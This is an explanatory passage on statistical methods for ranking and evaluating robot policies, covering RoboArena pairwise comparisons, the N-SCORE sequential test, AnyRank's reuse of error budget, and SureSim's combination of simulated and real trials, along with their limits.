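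RoboArena collected 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies. To get a reference ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, totaling 4,284 trials. RoboArena's rankings agreed with this reference better than those from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 episodes per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a high correlation.

This result favours RoboArena somewhat, because the reference came from the same scenes and tasks as its comparisons, while the conventional test used different ones. The high correlation after 100 comparisons is also partly due to PG-Bin, a policy so weak that any test would rank it last. Evaluators at seven institutions chose the scenes, which are more varied than one laboratory's tasks but aren't a random sample of the places where people will use robots. Atreya and colleagues add that letting evaluators choose makes it hard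 to study one change at a time, such as a new camera angle.

A ranking by preferences can also differ from a ranking by average performance, however many comparisons it uses. Badithela and colleagues give an example in *AnyRank*. One policy completes the whole task 70% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing, so its average progress is 0.70. Another always gets 80% or 90% of the way, for an average of 0.85. The first policy wins 70% of their comparisons and ranks higher under the Bradley–Terry model. *AnyRank* counts this as an error, but a developer who gains nothing from an unfinished task would prefer the first policy.

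A more practical problem is that the model always produces a complete ranking. In a ranking of 15 RoboArena policies, it placed one policy fourth after only eight comparisons.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A developer would like to stop testing once the better policy is clear. With ordinary significance tests this is unsafe, because someone who checks the result after every trial and stops at the first significant one has many chances to be fooled. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present a sequential test, N-SCORE, that allows such checking. To test whether a new policy beats an old one, it keeps an evidence score X that starts at 1. After each pair of trials,

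X becomes X × (1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)),

where r_new and r_old are the two results, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets from earlier trials only. With ξ = 0.5, X grows by half whenever only the new policy succeeds, halves whenever only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. The developer may declare the new policy better once X reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false claim. For α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, which takes eight wins in a row at ξ = 0.5.

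If the new policy is no better than the old one, X doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that X has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the testing goes on. The developer can therefore check X after every trial without raising the risk of wrongly concluding that the new policy is better.

Snyder and colleagues applied sequential tests to existing records of five real-robot tasks, which had used 50 trials per policy on each task, or 500 in total. When trials were scored only as success or failure, the most efficient sequential test, an earlier method called STEP, would have needed 376 trials. With partial credit for completed steps, N-SCORE would have needed 286, which is 43% fewer than the original 500. The reduction depends on the original choice of 50 trials, which was arbitrary. On one task, neither test reached a decision within 50 trials per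 policy.

### AnyRank moves the error budget to the undecided pairs

Ranking several policies requires many such tests. Seven policies, for example, form 21 pairs, and each additional test raises the chance of at least one false claim. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk equally among the pairs. AnyRank, which uses N-SCORE for each pair, improves on this by reusing the risk.

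Suppose a developer accepts a 10% risk of any error in a ranking of three policies. Each of the three pairs starts with a third of that risk, so its evidence score must reach 30. Once one pair is decided, its share of the risk is split between the other two, and their thresholds fall to 20. Once a second pair is decided, the threshold for the last pair falls to 10. Under the Bonferroni correction, all three thresholds would stay at 30.

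AnyRank also chooses which policy to run next. A pair's test can only advance when both policies have had another trial, so the policy with fewer trials delays it. AnyRank picks policies at random, but is more likely to pick those delaying the undecided pairs with the largest shares of the risk. If it has already established that A beats B and B beats C, it ranks A above C without further trials. Testing ends when every pair is decided or the trials run out, but the developer can also stop earlier and keep a partial ranking. Whenever testing stops, the chance that the ranking contains any wrong pair is at most the chosen 10%, assuming that no two policies have exactly the same average performance.

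A ranking from a simulator or video model can guide how the developer first divides the allowed risk of error among pairs of policies. Pairs that it predicts to be far apart get larger shares, because real trials should settle them quickly and free their shares for the remaining pairs. The developer has to fix this division before the first real trial, and the simulated results never count as evidence. A misleading simulator can therefore waste trials, but it can't raise the risk of a wrong ranking above the limit.

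On records of four RoboArena policies, AnyRank needed about half as many trials as the Bonferroni correction. In tests with artificial data, it needed 1,554 trials for five policies, compared with 1,683 for Bonferroni, and 3,259 for ten policies, compared with 5,191. Most of the gain came from reusing the risk. A good video-model ranking saved only another 4% on the towel-folding task, and a poor one on the carrot task required slightly more trials than using none.

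Even with all the available trials of the seven original RoboArena policies, AnyRank couldn't order three of them, whose average progress scores were 0.430, 0.428 and 0.419. If the true gap between the first two is 0.002, separating them would take hundreds of thousands of trials. A developer can leave such a pair tied, because the worse policy would perform almost as well as the better one.

### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

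AnyRank uses simulated results only for planning. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, let them contribute to the estimate itself. Their method, SureSim, estimates one policy's average performance. The developer simulates the policy in many scenes and also runs it on the real robot in a random subset of n of them. If Yᵢ is the real score in scene i, fᵢ is the simulated score and N is the number of scenes with only a simulated score, the estimate is

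(average of all n + N simulated scores) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ).

The sum covers only the n paired scenes and corrects the simulator's bias. If the policy averages 0.76 over all simulated scenes, but in the paired scenes averages 0.80 in simulation and 0.70 in reality, the correction is 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10 and the estimate is 0.76 − 0.10 = 0.66.

The confidence interval around this estimate is valid for any number of trials, even if the simulator is inaccurate. It requires scores with known limits, such as 0 and 1, and scenes drawn independently from the same distribution, including those that are only simulated.

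The experiments met the last condition only roughly. The robot handled about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulated objects came from an existing collection of 3D models. In one test of the policy π0, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the extra ones, which suggests that the extra objects were somewhat harder. Because the correction is measured only on the paired objects, it can't remove such a difference.

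More simulation narrows the interval only up to a point. Once N is very large, what remains is the uncertainty in the correction, which depends on how much Yᵢ − fᵢ varies between scenes. Simulation therefore helps only if this difference varies less than the real scores do. Since

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2ρ·s_Y·s_f,

where s_Y and s_f are the standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores, the condition is ρ > s_f/(2s_Y). If the two sets of scores are equally spread out, the correlation must be above 0.5. The table shows three tests with 60 paired trials each:

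| Policy and test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last test, subtracting the simulated scores doubled the variance, so real trials alone gave a better estimate. The simulator's average of 0.93 was close to the real robot's 0.98, but the policy almost always succeeded, so there were few failures for the simulator to predict.

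The correlation here is across scenes for a single policy, whereas the earlier simulator studies correlated the average scores of different policies. A simulator can therefore rank policies well and still save no trials with SureSim, if it gets their averages right but can't predict which scenes each one fails in. SureSim also doesn't produce a ranking. A developer could calculate an interval for each policy and rank two policies when their intervals don't overlap, but this usually takes more trials than testing the difference directly.

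### Conditions that nobody sampled

The guarantees of AnyRank and SureSim apply only to the conditions from which the developer drew the trials. In *AnyRank*, Badithela and colleagues say that expected success rates can't be meaningfully compared under arbitrary shifts. They checked the records of their 34 policies for gradual changes during testing, such as a camera slipping out of place, and found no significant drift.

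Random sampling from the target setting limits how common an untested condition is likely to be. If none of 300 randomly chosen homes has a wet kitchen floor, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of homes do. Trials run only in a dry laboratory give no such limit. A ranking with a 10% risk of error in that laboratory could be completely reversed on wet floors, and more laboratory trials would only make the developer more confident in the laboratory ranking.
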